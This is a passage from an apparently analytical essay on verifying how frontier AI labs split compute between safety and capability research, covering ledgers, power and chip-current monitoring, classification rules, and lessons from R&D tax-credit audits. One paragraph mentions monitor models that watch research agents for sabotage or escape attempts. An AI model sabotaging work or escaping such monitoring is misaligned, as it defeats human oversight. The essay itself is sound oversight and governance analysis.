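| Serving customers, not trained on | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, trained on | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The 1 percent follows from their totals.) They count the customer traffic that the lab trains on as capabilities R&D, which brings the capabilities total to 66 percent in the first example and 20 percent in the second. Non-capabilities R&D in the first example is about 6 percent of all R&D compute, close to what Anthropic reported for safety. Internal inference is not listed separately because the lab divides it between the two kinds of R&D. The disclosure therefore would not show how much AI labor the lab used, although the lab's database would.

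Dean and Larsen propose that the lab publish these figures in its SB 53 framework, where a false number is punishable, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with stronger penalties. They acknowledge that executives could still lie or be misled by employees, but they expect a chief executive who might be punished for a false figure to have the company check it carefully before publishing it.

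The last step is for an outside auditor to verify the disclosure. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) writes that auditors have to confirm both that the compute they can see follows the claimed split and that the lab has no other compute. He argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI needs both checks, even one that only requires safeguards, because a lab could switch the safeguards off on chips that nobody was watching. He considers publication desirable but less necessary than verification, so a regulator could have a working audit of a lab's compute while the public saw none of the results.

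### Making the hours add up

The central check on a ledger is a sum:

installed chips × hours in the period = declared use + idle time

For the invented lab in June, in millions of H100-equivalent hours:

| Item | Hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Installed: 1 million H100-equivalents × 720 hours | 720 |
| R&D | 432 |
| Serving customers | 216 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 36 |
| Idle | 36 |
| Total declared | 720 |

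Now suppose that an auditor counts the machines and finds 1,010,000 H100-equivalents. The lab had 727.2 million H100-hours available that month and has accounted for 720 million. The gap is only 1 percent, but it equals 7.2 million hours, or 10,000 H100s running all month. At that rate, the unaccounted-for compute could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, SB 53's threshold, in about five months.

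The gap may have an innocent explanation. The extra machines could have arrived on 29 June, or the lab could have left out a cluster that it was returning to a cloud company. The auditor needs to find out which machines account for the gap and what the lab used them for.

The sum only works as a check if the lab measures idle time separately. If a lab subtracted its logged jobs from the total and called the rest idle, the ledger would always balance, and any job missing from the log would be counted as idle time. Dean and Larsen describe idle compute as something the lab estimates, and in their example it is 7 percent. At the invented lab, 7 percent would be 50 million hours a month, about twice as much as safety research uses. An auditor would therefore want evidence for the idle hours, such as repair tickets, delivery dates and a list of the machines on standby.

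Cloud invoices help confirm the number of installed chips. Cloud companies generally charge for reserved chips whether or not the customer uses them, so an invoice is better evidence of how many chips a lab had than of how busy they were. The auditor should compare hours as well as dollars. At $1.44 an hour, the rough average from Anthropic's accounts, the missing 7.2 million hours would cost about $10 million, or 1 percent of the invented lab's monthly bill. Price changes could easily hide that. According to Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?*, Amazon's cloud division raised the price of one kind of H100 rental by 15 percent, from $5.19 an hour in August to $5.97 in October. At the October price, the same hours would cost $43 million, so an auditor would be more likely to notice capacity that the lab rented in a hurry.

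Invoices don't cover chips that a lab owns, but the auditor can check those using purchase records, building leases and electricity contracts. With their servers and other equipment, 10,000 H100s need about 14.5 megawatts, which somebody has to supply. But the auditor has to know that a site exists before asking for its electricity bill. The lab's list of sites is therefore one of the most important documents to check against outside sources, including cloud companies and landlords.

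Power readings can test the ledger's line for idle chips, because a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one. They work best for one hall at a time. The invented lab would draw about 1.45 gigawatts at full load, and its total would vary by more than 1 percent as jobs started and stopped. The 14.5 megawatts drawn by 10,000 busy chips would therefore not stand out if the chips were spread over many sites. If a single hall of supposedly idle machines drew that much, the ledger would be plainly wrong.

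Sensors on individual chips give more detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil outside the chip to record 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current. He fitted a statistical model to the current from permitted work only (idle time and inference), then tested whether it could distinguish training. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of time windows containing training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

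For a compute ledger, this would be a good check on the idle and customer lines. It would not help within R&D, where training is expected whatever its purpose. If the false-alarm rate held for other chips (one alarm is weak evidence for a rate), monitors on the 50,000 chips that the invented lab declared idle would raise more than 5,000 false alarms an hour. An auditor would have to monitor a small sample or ignore brief alarms.

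Kimpson also found that the method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When he left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the declared idle time, so the omission would be obvious. But if the operator ran training during the recording, the monitor could later raise no alarm on either hidden training or permitted work. The auditor would need to be present for the recording or make it independently.

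### Four questions for every entry

Financial auditors check whether an account is complete, whether the recorded events happened, and whether they are in the right period and category. The same checks apply to a compute ledger, and each one catches a different kind of misreporting.

To check that the record is complete, an auditor might pick 200 machines at random from the racks and look for each one's hours in the database. This catches machines that the lab left off its inventory and jobs that bypassed the logging system. It works only at sites the auditor knows about, so the auditor also has to check the list of sites against invoices and leases.

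Compute that belongs to somebody else is harder to find, because its hours are missing from both of the totals being compared. A lab could pay another company to generate training data or run experiments, and receive only the results. Lifland mentions that a lab could also use another company's public models for its own research. Auditors could look for this compute in payments other than cloud bills, such as contracts for data, research partnerships and subscriptions to rival models. The AI Futures Project would have labs agree not to buy any AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. A ban on purchases would be easier to enforce than a limit, because any purchase an auditor found would be a violation. The project also suggests that if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, employee interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify the split without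 auditors inside the company.

To check whether recorded work happened, the auditor traces ledger entries back to the machines. If the ledger contains an interpretability job of 50,000 chip-hours, there should be a matching record in the software that assigns jobs to chips, some output, and a person who remembers running it. The hours should also match the time the chips were in use. If the lab reserved 1,000 chips for the interpretability team for 50 hours and the team used them for 20, the ledger should list 20,000 chip-hours of research and 30,000 idle.

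A lab that wants to report a high safety share has a reason to overstate safety research and understate total compute. The auditor should therefore focus on whether the recorded safety work happened, and more on what is missing when checking capability research and the inventory. A random sample from the whole ledger would consist mostly of capability jobs, because there are so many more of them, and the lab has the least reason to invent those entries.

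To check that hours are recorded in the right period, an auditor starts with jobs that cross a boundary between periods. The 96,000-hour job in the sample log would take two days on 2,000 chips. If it began at noon on the last day of a two-week period, a quarter of its hours would belong to that period and the rest to the next. A lab that put all of them in one period would gain little, because the next disclosure would have the opposite error and an auditor comparing successive periods would notice.

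Other timing problems don't cancel out. The AI Futures Project warns that before a limit on research takes effect, labs might generate large amounts of training data to use later. The compute hours spent generating it would be recorded in the correct period, so the only sign would be a surge in use before the limit began. An auditor could ask how much data the lab had stored when the limit began and measure how much of that data was used in later runs.

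The published figure for customer traffic that a lab trains on can become too low, because the lab may serve a request in June and decide in September to train on it. The invented lab uses 216 million hours a month to serve customers. If it trained on the same fraction of that traffic as the lab in Dean and Larsen's first example, about 20 million of those hours would count toward capabilities, nearly as many as safety research uses. The lab would have to correct old disclosures whenever it trained on old traffic, and the auditor would have to check the datasets of new training runs against the customer logs.

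A safety share depends most on whether each job is in the right category. If the invented lab had hidden 7.2 million hours of capability research, its true safety share would be 5.9 percent of R&D compute instead of the 6 percent it claimed. If it relabeled the same number of hours as safety research, it could claim 7.7 percent, and the ledger would still balance and match every invoice and power reading. An auditor can use the code, datasets and links in each entry as evidence of what a job was for, but would need more than the ledger to decide.

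### Would the error stay near 6 percent?

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their plan is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give labs a strong reason to cheat. In their two example disclosures, one lab uses 66 percent of its compute for capability research and the other has to stay at 20 percent. If each secretly used one more percentage point of its compute for capability research, the first would increase its capability compute by 1.5 percent and the second by 5 percent. The second lab would also know that its competitors face the same temptation.

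They list seven ways to attack the process. In their diagram, five occur when jobs enter the log and two occur between the log and the published figures. They worry most about companies using compute at outside companies and mislabeling capability work, because both can happen without anyone telling an outright lie. A team leader under pressure might sincerely believe that a borderline project belongs with safety, and a hundred such decisions could change the total substantially. They recommend that each disclosure explicitly state that the company is doing neither, which would make it harder for an executive who signed it to claim a misunderstanding.

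Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under this pressure. How useful that is to an outsider depends on what the 6 percent is a percentage of. An error of 6 percent on each line would be excellent. The invented lab's 25.9 million hours of safety research could be wrong by 1.6 million, and its true share of R&D compute would be between 5.6 and 6.4 percent. An error of 6 percent of all compute would be 43 million hours, which is more than the lab's entire safety research. The lab could then claim that safety research was 6 percent of its R&D compute when it had done none.

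Dean and Larsen want to slow AI down, and the wider error is still tolerable for that purpose. They estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very fast progress driven by AI research) by about a year. A lab that claimed 15 percent might really use 21 percent, or 40 percent more compute. In Gan's model, where the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, that lab would advance about 18 percent faster than if it kept to the cap. The cap would be less effective, but the lab would still advance much more slowly than if it used 66 percent.

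Whichever base applies, a figure like 6 percent depends on several assumptions, including that the auditors have found all the lab's compute. If they missed a data centre with a tenth of the lab's chips, they could classify everything else correctly and still be wrong by more than 6 percent.

The estimate also depends on an assumption about how errors combine. Suppose the inventory could be off by 1 percent of all compute, the logs by 2 percent and the classification by 3 percent. At an honest lab these errors would be unrelated and would often partly cancel, so the typical combined error would be about 3.7 percent. A lab that wanted to mislead would skew all three in the same direction, making the error 6 percent. An estimate that has to be reliable even for such a lab must therefore add the errors.

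An error rate is also meaningful only if there is a right answer. Mixed work uses 60.5 million hours a month at the invented lab, or 8.4 percent of all its compute, so a disagreement about how to count it could exceed the whole 6 percent. Auditors who used Dean and Larsen's rule, which counts all mixed work as capability research, could agree on more cases, though they would still have to decide whether a job benefited capabilities at all.

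With a disclosure every two weeks, the lab's staff would see 26 audits a year and could also learn which records the auditors usually opened. An error rate from the first audit might not hold for the tenth unless the auditors changed their methods.

Dean and Larsen say that they published quickly because the matter is urgent, and that they are not very confident in any given detail. Six percent is best read as a target, which a lab and its auditor could test before anyone relied on it. Someone outside the audit team would plant 50 false entries of different kinds in a copy of the ledger, and the auditors would search for them without knowing how many there were or where. If they found 45, they would have a rough estimate of the share they miss. Real misreporting would probably be harder to find than planted errors, so the test would overstate how much of it the auditors catch.

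How accurate the ledger has to be also depends on the rule it supports. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists what a regulator would have to observe under each of six rules for slowing a lab. Under a full pause, in which all compute serves customers, the regulator only needs to know that no compute trains or improves models. A ledger with power readings comes close to showing that, because any training would be a violation. If labs could use only older models for their research, the regulator would need to know which model they use for capability research, and Dean and Larsen's log has a field for the model behind each inference job. Under a minimum share for safety research, the regulator has to see how the lab classifies its compute and what safety research it publishes, and chip counts and power readings are evidence of neither.

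## Judging what a workload is for

An auditor can check chip-hours against machines, invoices and power readings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects that measuring compute will allow clear benchmarks for verification. A workload's purpose is harder to check because it depends on why somebody approved the job and how the lab later uses the result. The same chip-hour can serve two purposes, and its purpose can change months after the job finishes.

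### One training run with two aims

Suppose the invented lab trains a model to follow instructions and report honestly on its work. The model gets programming tasks such as fixing a bug and reporting whether the program now passes its tests. A second model grades the program and the report, and the first gets a reward for following the instruction and for admitting when it failed. The run takes 144,000 chip-hours.

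An alignment researcher could want to train a coding agent to describe its work accurately because people will soon depend on AI agents to report on research that nobody has time to check. A product manager could want the same training because customers leave when a coding agent claims to have fixed a bug that is still there. Both runs would use the same tasks, grader and code, draw the same power, generate the same network traffic and produce the same weights. Any rule based only on these things has to give both runs the same label, and more detailed logs would not help because they would also match.

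Technical checks have the same limit. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims they could prove: that some chips run only inference, that a lab is using a particular model that passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. The honesty run could follow agreed code and data no matter who had asked for it.

The kind of computation used to be a better clue to a workload's purpose. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns from a huge body of text. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with staff from Google DeepMind, this stage took 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Labs now also use significant compute on reward models, synthetic data and reasoning training, all of which can make models more capable. A large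 reinforcement-learning job could therefore be for the next product or for an alignment project.

The evidence of what a training run was for is mostly in the records around it. A researcher worried about deception would probably test the finished model in situations where lying would benefit it, while a product manager would look at complaints and renewals. The lab might then publish the method, build the weights into its next product, or abandon both. An auditor with an employee-level account could read all these records and still be unable to decide, because the researcher and the manager may have signed the same proposal. In that case the run had both purposes, and more access would not reveal a single true one.

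It can help to ask whether the lab would have run the job for the product alone. If the product team had already budgeted for the 144,000 hours, counting them as safety research would raise the reported safety share without adding any safety work. The evidence would have to come from earlier plans and budgets, because the lab never had to decide whether the product alone justified the job.

### Jobs whose purpose changes later

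Interpretability research can reduce the compute needed for training. For example, a 50,000-hour study of how a model stores facts might show that part of the network does nothing useful, and the training team might then remove that part. If this saves 2 percent of a 35-million-hour training run, it saves 700,000 hours, or 14 times what the study used. The researchers ran the study only to understand the model, so the safety label was accurate at the time. The lab's disclosure for that fortnight would list the 50,000 hours as safety research, even though the study did more for the next model than many capability experiments.

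Labs can also use tests as training material. The last entry in Dean and Larsen's sample log is an R&D job of 12,400 chip-hours that uses a script called evals.py and a dataset called rl-envs-v2. The script's name suggests a test, but the dataset's name suggests reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks that a model attempts for rewards. Testing whether a model can automate research requires research tasks and an automatic way to score them, and so does training a model to do research. The job could therefore be either a test for a dangerous capability or training that develops it.

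An auditor could trace the dataset, because it would appear in the log again if a later job trained on it. Dean and Larsen's rule for customer traffic that a lab trains on includes paraphrased traffic. The rule could also cover tests that the lab rewrites as training tasks, but the auditor would have to recognise the rewritten tests.

Monitors are models that watch research agents for sabotage or attempts to escape, and their classification is disputable. The AI Futures Project mentions better monitoring as a safety use that can need large amounts of compute. But a lab that trusts its monitors can let more agents work with less human supervision, which speeds up whatever the agents are doing. Monitoring also grows with the research it covers. Suppose monitors use 5 chip-hours for every 100 that the agents use, and the invented lab expands its capability agents from 40 million to 80 million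 chip-hours a month. Monitoring rises from 2 million to 4 million chip-hours. If monitoring counts as safety research, doubling the lab's automated capability research raises its safety total by about 8 percent.

Dean and Larsen's log links each monitor to the workloads it watches, so the lab could give the monitor the same label as those workloads. Monitoring agents that do capability research would then count as capability research, which would give a lab with a limit on capability compute a reason to monitor its agents less.

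Safety research done by agents is also hard to classify. IFP describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar 5 to 7 days. Records of how agents form and test hypotheses in such a project are also good material for training agents to do capability research, even though all the project's compute would seem to be safety compute. Whether the project helped capabilities could therefore depend on whether somebody decides a year later to train on those records.

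### Sorting by team, aim or effect

The easiest rule to audit is to sort jobs by the team that owns them. Every R&D job in Dean and Larsen's log has an owner, whom an auditor can look up on the staff list. But the invented lab could raise its safety share from 6 to 20 percent by moving the people who do mixed work into a department called Alignment. The auditor could catch this by recalculating earlier months as if the new department had always existed. If the share for those months is also 20 percent, the increase came only from the reorganisation. The rule is less useful for AI labor, because one researcher may launch hundreds of agents on both safety and capabilities work and own every job.

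Sorting by stated aim avoids some of this. Each job would link to a proposal, written before it started, that explained what the researchers wanted to learn and how they would judge success. A dated proposal is hard to rewrite later, and a false one is evidence against whoever wrote it. Tax inspectors look for similar records when a company claims relief for research. But aims are easy to state, and the proposal for the honesty run could truthfully give either safety or capabilities as its aim. An auditor should therefore pay more attention to how the team judged success than to the aim it stated. If a team said it was studying deception but recorded only coding scores, its label is probably wrong.

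The AI Futures Project prefers the publication rule, but also describes a rule based on effects that it considers competitive. Auditors would verify that compute went to safety research, and would estimate how much the lab could gain by using any capability insights from that research in its frontier models. The regulator would adjust the required safety minimum according to those gains. This rule handles the interpretability study better than a fixed label does, because the auditors would consider the 700,000 hours the study saved as well as the 50,000 it used.

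It would also be difficult for the auditors, since the lab knows much more than they do about what would improve its models. They could measure an insight's value by building it into a model and testing the result, but that would be a capability experiment, which the lab might welcome. They would also have to estimate the value of many results before anyone had found a use for them.

IFP would sort research by how dangerous it is. Under its version of pacing, the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage labs to move resources to serving customers, building applications or making further AI research safer. A safety team's agents could cross a threshold by redesigning a model's training without supervision, while an ordinary product experiment might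 not. IFP leaves open which activities would be on the list. It also counts strengthening society's defences as a way to make AI research safer, so a lab could satisfy IFP's goal by moving compute from capability research to defences against engineered viruses, without doing anything more to make its own models safe.

### Counting all mixed work as capability research

Dean and Larsen count any job that has a positive effect on capabilities as capability research, even if it also serves safety. Their main examples of capability compute are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. Under this definition, the honesty run is capability research, regardless of who owns it or what its proposal says.

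If auditors took "any positive effect" literally, they would have very little safety research to count. Most successful alignment work makes a model at least slightly more useful, and even a failed experiment can teach a lab something about training. Dean and Larsen describe the other categories less strictly. Non-capabilities R&D has "minimal" side effects on capabilities, and internal inference counts as safety if it has no "significant" ones. This wording lets safety research have some effect on capabilities, so auditors again have to estimate effects.

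Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a lab can't use its non-capability compute for work that greatly benefits capabilities. That standard is reasonable for limiting capability research, which is their aim, but it is less helpful for checking a safety share, because work that does nothing for capabilities may do nothing for safety either. Their summary of the plan, however, uses "non-capabilities R&D" as another name for safety research.

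The rule also gives labs a reason to drop mixed work. If the invented lab had to keep capability research to 20 percent of its compute, as in Dean and Larsen's example, it would have 144 million hours a month for that research. Its current mixed work would use 42 percent of those hours. Every hour of honesty training would take an hour from training a stronger model, and the lab would often choose the stronger model. The only safety research outside the limit would have little value for the lab's products. This would be a bad result if labs mostly adopt safety methods that also improve their products.

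*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on the total compute that AI companies use for internal R&D. An auditor would only have to separate research from serving customers, not safety from capabilities. But a lab that had to halve its R&D could cut safety research first, because capability research brings in more money. To prevent that, a regulator would need to set a safety minimum within the cap and decide what counted toward it. Lifland's preferred restriction, a cap on compute for AI R&D, also depends on the distinction between safety and capabilities, because he lists safety R&D as a separate category.

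### Publishing the work instead of judging it

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to separate safety from capability research, because labs know much more about their own work than regulators and most research will probably mix the two. The project would therefore let labs count nearly any research toward a safety minimum if they published it. A lab could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits that work on AI safety. For most jobs, auditors would check whether the code and results were published, which is much easier than establishing what a researcher intended.

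The rule relies on incentives. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with all its competitors. If a $10 million experiment led to a better training method, for example, the lab would have to publish the method and let its rivals use it for free, when keeping it secret would have given the lab an advantage. Publication also makes flagrant abuse easy to notice, because outside researchers would soon point out that a lab's safety papers were about faster pre-training.

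The incentive is weaker if the minimum forces a lab to do more safety research than it would choose to. The lab then has to spend the $10 million on published research either way, and it might still prefer capability research because that at least improves its products. The argument works best when rivals gain as much from a published method as the lab does. They would gain less from a method that suits only the lab's own chips or depends on data that nobody else has. They would also be behind if the lab published three months after it started using the method. Auditors would have to watch for research chosen for these reasons, which requires some of the judgment that publication was meant to replace.

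Stricter limits on secrecy give a lab more reason to keep its best code out of safety experiments for fear of leaks, as the AI Futures Project concedes. Researchers would then study older or simplified systems. Allowing more secrecy would make the experiments more realistic, but would also make it easier for a lab to pass off capability research as safety work.

Leaks could also help foreign competitors. The project estimates that US companies are 4 to 8 months ahead of China in raw capabilities. It thinks much of China's progress comes from algorithms discovered in America and from distilling American models (training a model on their outputs). It therefore considers publishing all AI research less desirable if the United States acts alone than under an international agreement, and its domestic proposal covers only safety research.

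Some safety research should not be public. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might be useful to that person. Even a harmless test becomes less reliable after publication, because its questions can end up in labs' training data. The rule would need an exception for such tests, and somebody would have to decide which jobs qualified. In a related proposal, the project suggests that labs could be banned from doing any safety research outside the published allocation, which would make everything else easy to classify. Without an exception, that ban would also stop tests that are too dangerous to publish.

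The project leaves open how best to apply the rule and would start with a minimum of about 5 percent. Labs could withhold code that the regulator had exempted in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. The regulator would adjust the details until the scheme seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress, then raise the minimum to perhaps 25 percent.

Starting with a low minimum limits the damage if labs abuse the rule. At the invented lab, 5 percent of all compute is 36 million hours a month. If the lab took those hours from its customers and used them for capability research, its capability compute would rise by about 10 percent. With a 25 percent minimum, the same abuse would raise it by 52 percent.

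The rules disagree about some of the jobs described above:

| Rule | Honesty run owned by the product team | Interpretability study that later makes training cheaper | Safety team's tests, later reused for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or owner | Capability | Safety | Safety |
| Stated aim | Depends on the proposal | Safety | Safety |
| Expected effect | Capability, if auditors expect a better product | Safety, unless auditors foresee the saving | Capability, if auditors foresee the reuse |
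| All mixed work is capability | Capability | Safety at first, capability if the lab revises old records | Safety at first, capability if the lab revises old records |
| Publication | Safety, if published | Safety, if the lab also publishes the saving | Safety, if the tests can be published |

### What spillovers do to an allocation rule

Safety research can speed up capability research even if labs label every workload honestly. Gan calls this a capability spillover, and it affects what share of compute a regulator should require for safety. In Gan's model, the regulator tries to make a catastrophe less likely while limiting how much service customers lose and how long each new capability is delayed. The regulator may have to commit to a constant share before knowing how well safety research works. Among the rules Gan tested, this early commitment makes the outcome only slightly worse if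 safety work does not also advance capabilities. Spillovers matter more because they change how much lost service and delay a rule causes, so a regulator who learns about them may find that a different division of compute keeps both within the limits.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts include a guess at the size of the spillover. They assume that a lab using 25 percent of its compute for published safety research gets a side benefit equal to using another 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's model, an unrestricted lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research. The project's limits would leave 5 percent, so by Gan's square-root formula, progress at a given capability and date would run at √(5 ÷ 50), or 32 percent of full speed. The spillover would raise the effective share to 10 percent and the pace to 45 percent of full speed, about 40 percent faster than the capability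 limit alone implies.

The source of the safety compute matters too. Suppose Gan's unrestricted lab raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute and takes all of the increase from serving customers. Without spillovers, every capability would arrive on its original date. With the project's spillover, effective capability compute would rise from 51 to 55 percent of the total, and progress would be about 4 percent faster. The safety researchers would have more compute but slightly less time before each new capability arrives. If the lab instead took the increase from capability research, progress would slow by 17 percent with the spillover and 23 percent without it. These figures are rough because they put one group's guess into another author's formula.

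Publication could make spillovers larger. If five labs of similar size each published safety research with a side benefit of 5 percent, each could in principle gain up to 25 percent from its own research and the others' combined. The real gain would be smaller because much of the research would overlap. The publication rule makes mislabelling less attractive, but it also spreads the benefits of honest research more widely.

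The project's remedy is to measure how capable the labs' models become and adjust the compute shares if progress is too fast. This works even if nobody can classify the research correctly. But the measurements would reflect better hardware and cleverer staff as well as spillovers, so a regulator could tell that progress had sped up but not which research was responsible.

### Testing whether the judges agree

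A classification rule is useful only if different people apply it the same way. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn, with some practice, to recognise whether an AI model is doing AI research at all, but it is much less hopeful that they could separate safety research from capabilities research. A lab and its auditors can test how well people, or the AI classifiers in Dean and Larsen's plan, would classify workloads.

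Two teams of auditors could each sort the same 200 R&D jobs, drawn so that a job's chance of selection is proportional to its compute, without consulting each other. Suppose each team puts 20 jobs under safety and 180 under capability, and they agree on 90 percent of the jobs. That sounds good, but teams that assigned the same numbers of labels at random would agree on about 82 percent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that corrects for chance:

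κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two teams classify the same 200 jobs and each labels 20 of them safety research, but only 10 jobs get that label from both. The teams agree on 90% of the jobs, but they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

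Small errors can also distort the safety share because there is so much more capability research than safety research. The invented lab has 25.9 million hours of safety research and, under Dean and Larsen's rule, 406.1 million hours of capability research. If auditors mistook 2 percent of the capability hours for safety, they would add 8.1 million hours to the safety total. If they also missed 10 percent of the real safety research, they would remove 2.6 million. They would report a safety share of 7.3 percent instead of 6, even though they had classified more than 97 percent of the hours correctly.

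High agreement would not prove the labels right, because both teams would read the same proposals and a misleading one could fool them both. An AI classifier trained on the lab's past decisions would tend to repeat those decisions, including any mistakes. The test should therefore include some jobs from a year or two ago whose later use the organisers know and the auditors do not. An old interpretability study would be a good choice if the lab has since used its findings to make training cheaper.

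Auditors could also report their disagreement instead of settling it. In the example, both teams classified 5 percent of the compute as safety research, and at least one team classified 15 percent that way. The lab could publish "between 5 and 15 percent", and readers would know that most of that range came from differences in judgment.

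## Learning from audits of research expense claims

Tax inspectors have decades of practice at deciding what work was for. Many governments reduce the taxes of companies that do research, which gives companies a reason to describe ordinary spending as research, and inspectors have to check those descriptions. Their disputes have produced court rulings on what counts as proof and, in Britain, a measured error rate, neither of which auditors of AI compute have so far.

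### The four-part test

The United States gives companies a tax credit of up to 20 percent of the amount by which their research spending exceeds a base figure. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025), guidance from the US tax authority, has four conditions for research to qualify:

1. The spending is of a kind that tax law treats as research, which means that it aims to resolve uncertainty about how to develop or improve a product.
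2. The work seeks technological information, so it relies on the natural sciences, engineering or computer science.
3. The company intends to use the results in a new or improved "business component", which is a product, process, computer program, technique, formula or invention that it sells or uses in its business.
4. Substantially all of the work consists of experimentation to improve function, performance, reliability or quality.

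"Substantially all" means at least 80 percent, measured by cost or by another reasonable method that the company applies consistently. A company has to meet the conditions for each business component separately. If a ship as a whole doesn't meet them, the company can apply them to a smaller part, such as the propulsion system.

An 80 percent rule would be risky for compute. If a regulator counted a whole project as safety research once 80 percent of its hours were for safety, the invented lab could count 6.5 million hours of capability research along with its 25.9 million hours of safety research. Its reported safety share would then rise from 6 to 7.5 percent of R&D compute. A regulator could avoid this by counting only the hours used for safety research.

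Tax law also excludes some work outright, including routine data collection and ordinary quality-control testing. A safety rule could copy that exclusion so that a lab couldn't raise its safety share by running the same evaluations repeatedly.

### Reporting by project

Companies could previously claim the research tax credit without listing their projects on Form 6765. For tax years that begin after 2025, most claimants must complete Section G of the form, which breaks research spending down by business component. They list the largest components first until they have covered 80 percent of the spending or reached 50 components, and put the rest on one combined line. Each component's name or code must match the company's own books.

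The US research tax credit form has a column for the cost of renting computers for each project. A frontier lab that claimed the credit for its cloud bills would therefore have to give the US government a partial breakdown of its research compute spending by project. The column covers only computers off the company's premises, and the company must not be their operator or primary user, so a lab that reserves a whole data centre might not qualify. US law also keeps tax returns confidential.

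Even a complete form might not show how much went to safety. At the invented lab, capability research makes up exactly 80 percent of R&D compute. If the lab had no other research costs and its capability projects were the largest, it could list them individually and put all its safety research on the combined line.

Large companies have another way to avoid listing a claim's components in detail. Under a directive named after the accounting standard ASC 730, a company with at least $10 million in assets can base its claim on the R&D expense in its audited accounts and report that amount as a single entry in Section G. If the entry covers 80 percent of the claim, the company doesn't have to list any other components.

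### Claims that failed for lack of records

In *Siemer Milling Company v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2019), the U.S. Tax Court considered an Illinois flour miller's claim to about $239,000 in research tax credits over two years. Siemer had clearly run tests, heating flour for different lengths of time, putting ozone into the milling process and measuring bacteria in the results. But many of its documents had no date or known author, and only one witness had taken part in the projects. The court found little evidence of a plan to test a hypothesis, analyse the results and test again, and it rejected the claims for every project.

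The court rejected the government's argument that a company needs staff with science or engineering degrees, and the argument that the same uncertainty can't last more than a year. Siemer still lost because it couldn't show how its tests were connected.

A shipbuilder lost for a related reason. It claimed $1,141,713 for developing 11 vessels, according to Tax Notes' *Tanker, Dry Dock Development Not Qualified for Research Credits*. It had never built a dry dock before, and the vessels in dispute were the first of their class. But an appeals court upheld the refusal in 2023 because the company had no principled way to work out how much of its employees' time went to experimentation, according to Justia's summary of *Little Sandy Coal Co., Inc v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2023). The Indiana Lawyer's *Shipbuilder not entitled to research tax credit, 7th Circuit affirms* quotes the judge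 calling the company's wage figures "arbitrary allocations". A lab that guessed that half of its alignment team's hours went to safety research would have the same problem.

A more recent U.S. Tax Court case, *Gary C. George and Robin A. George v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2026), shows what good evidence looks like. The owner of a chicken producer claimed tax credits for seven trials of vaccines, feed additives and a new breed between 2012 and 2014. In August 2014, late in that period, the company hired consultants to look for qualifying research. The judge had to decide whether the trials were real or "post hoc distortions of routine data collection".

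The company claimed to have experimented with the dose of an enzyme in late 2012, on flocks covered by 232 contracts. But the U.S. Tax Court (2026) found from the company's own feed records that every recipe the owners had identified contained the same 0.4 pounds of the enzyme per ton, so KPMG (2026) lists this trial among those that failed. By contrast, the court called the trial of the new breed the "cleanest example of the scientific method". The company had raised that breed alongside its usual one, sent birds to a university for analysis, and received a dated report.

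An AI lab can keep better records than a flour mill, because software can log every job with its date, settings and owner. An auditor could use the log as the court used the feed recipes. If a lab says it studied how different rewards affect deception, but all 40 logged training runs have the same reward settings, the study probably didn't happen as described.

In the chicken case, the company claimed about $63 million in feed costs over three years, though its birds would have eaten that feed whether or not they were in a trial. A lab could make a similar claim for customer traffic. If the invented lab tried a new safeguard on a tenth of its customer requests for a month, it could claim all 21.6 million hours it used to serve them, nearly as many as its safety teams use. A sensible rule would count only the compute that the trial added.

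### Why a clean financial audit doesn't help much

Under ASC 730, US companies generally record R&D as an expense when they incur it, because they can't be sure it will pay off. The international standard, IAS 38, treats research the same way but requires companies to record development costs as an asset once they can show, among other things, that the product is technically feasible. A financial auditor checks amounts, dates and categories but has no reason to ask whether an experiment had a hypothesis. Both standards also let a company report alignment and capability research on the same line, as in Anthropic's R&D expense.

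In Siemer's case, the same accounting firm certified the company's audits, prepared its tax returns and wrote the studies that supported its research claims. Although the firm had open access to the company's books for more than a decade, the court found that the studies contained very little evidence of experimentation.

### How often claims are wrong

Court cases involve only claims that somebody chose to challenge, so they are a poor guide to how common errors are. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has a better method, the random enquiry programme described in its *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024*. Staff inspect a representative sample of claims in detail, including claims that look fine.

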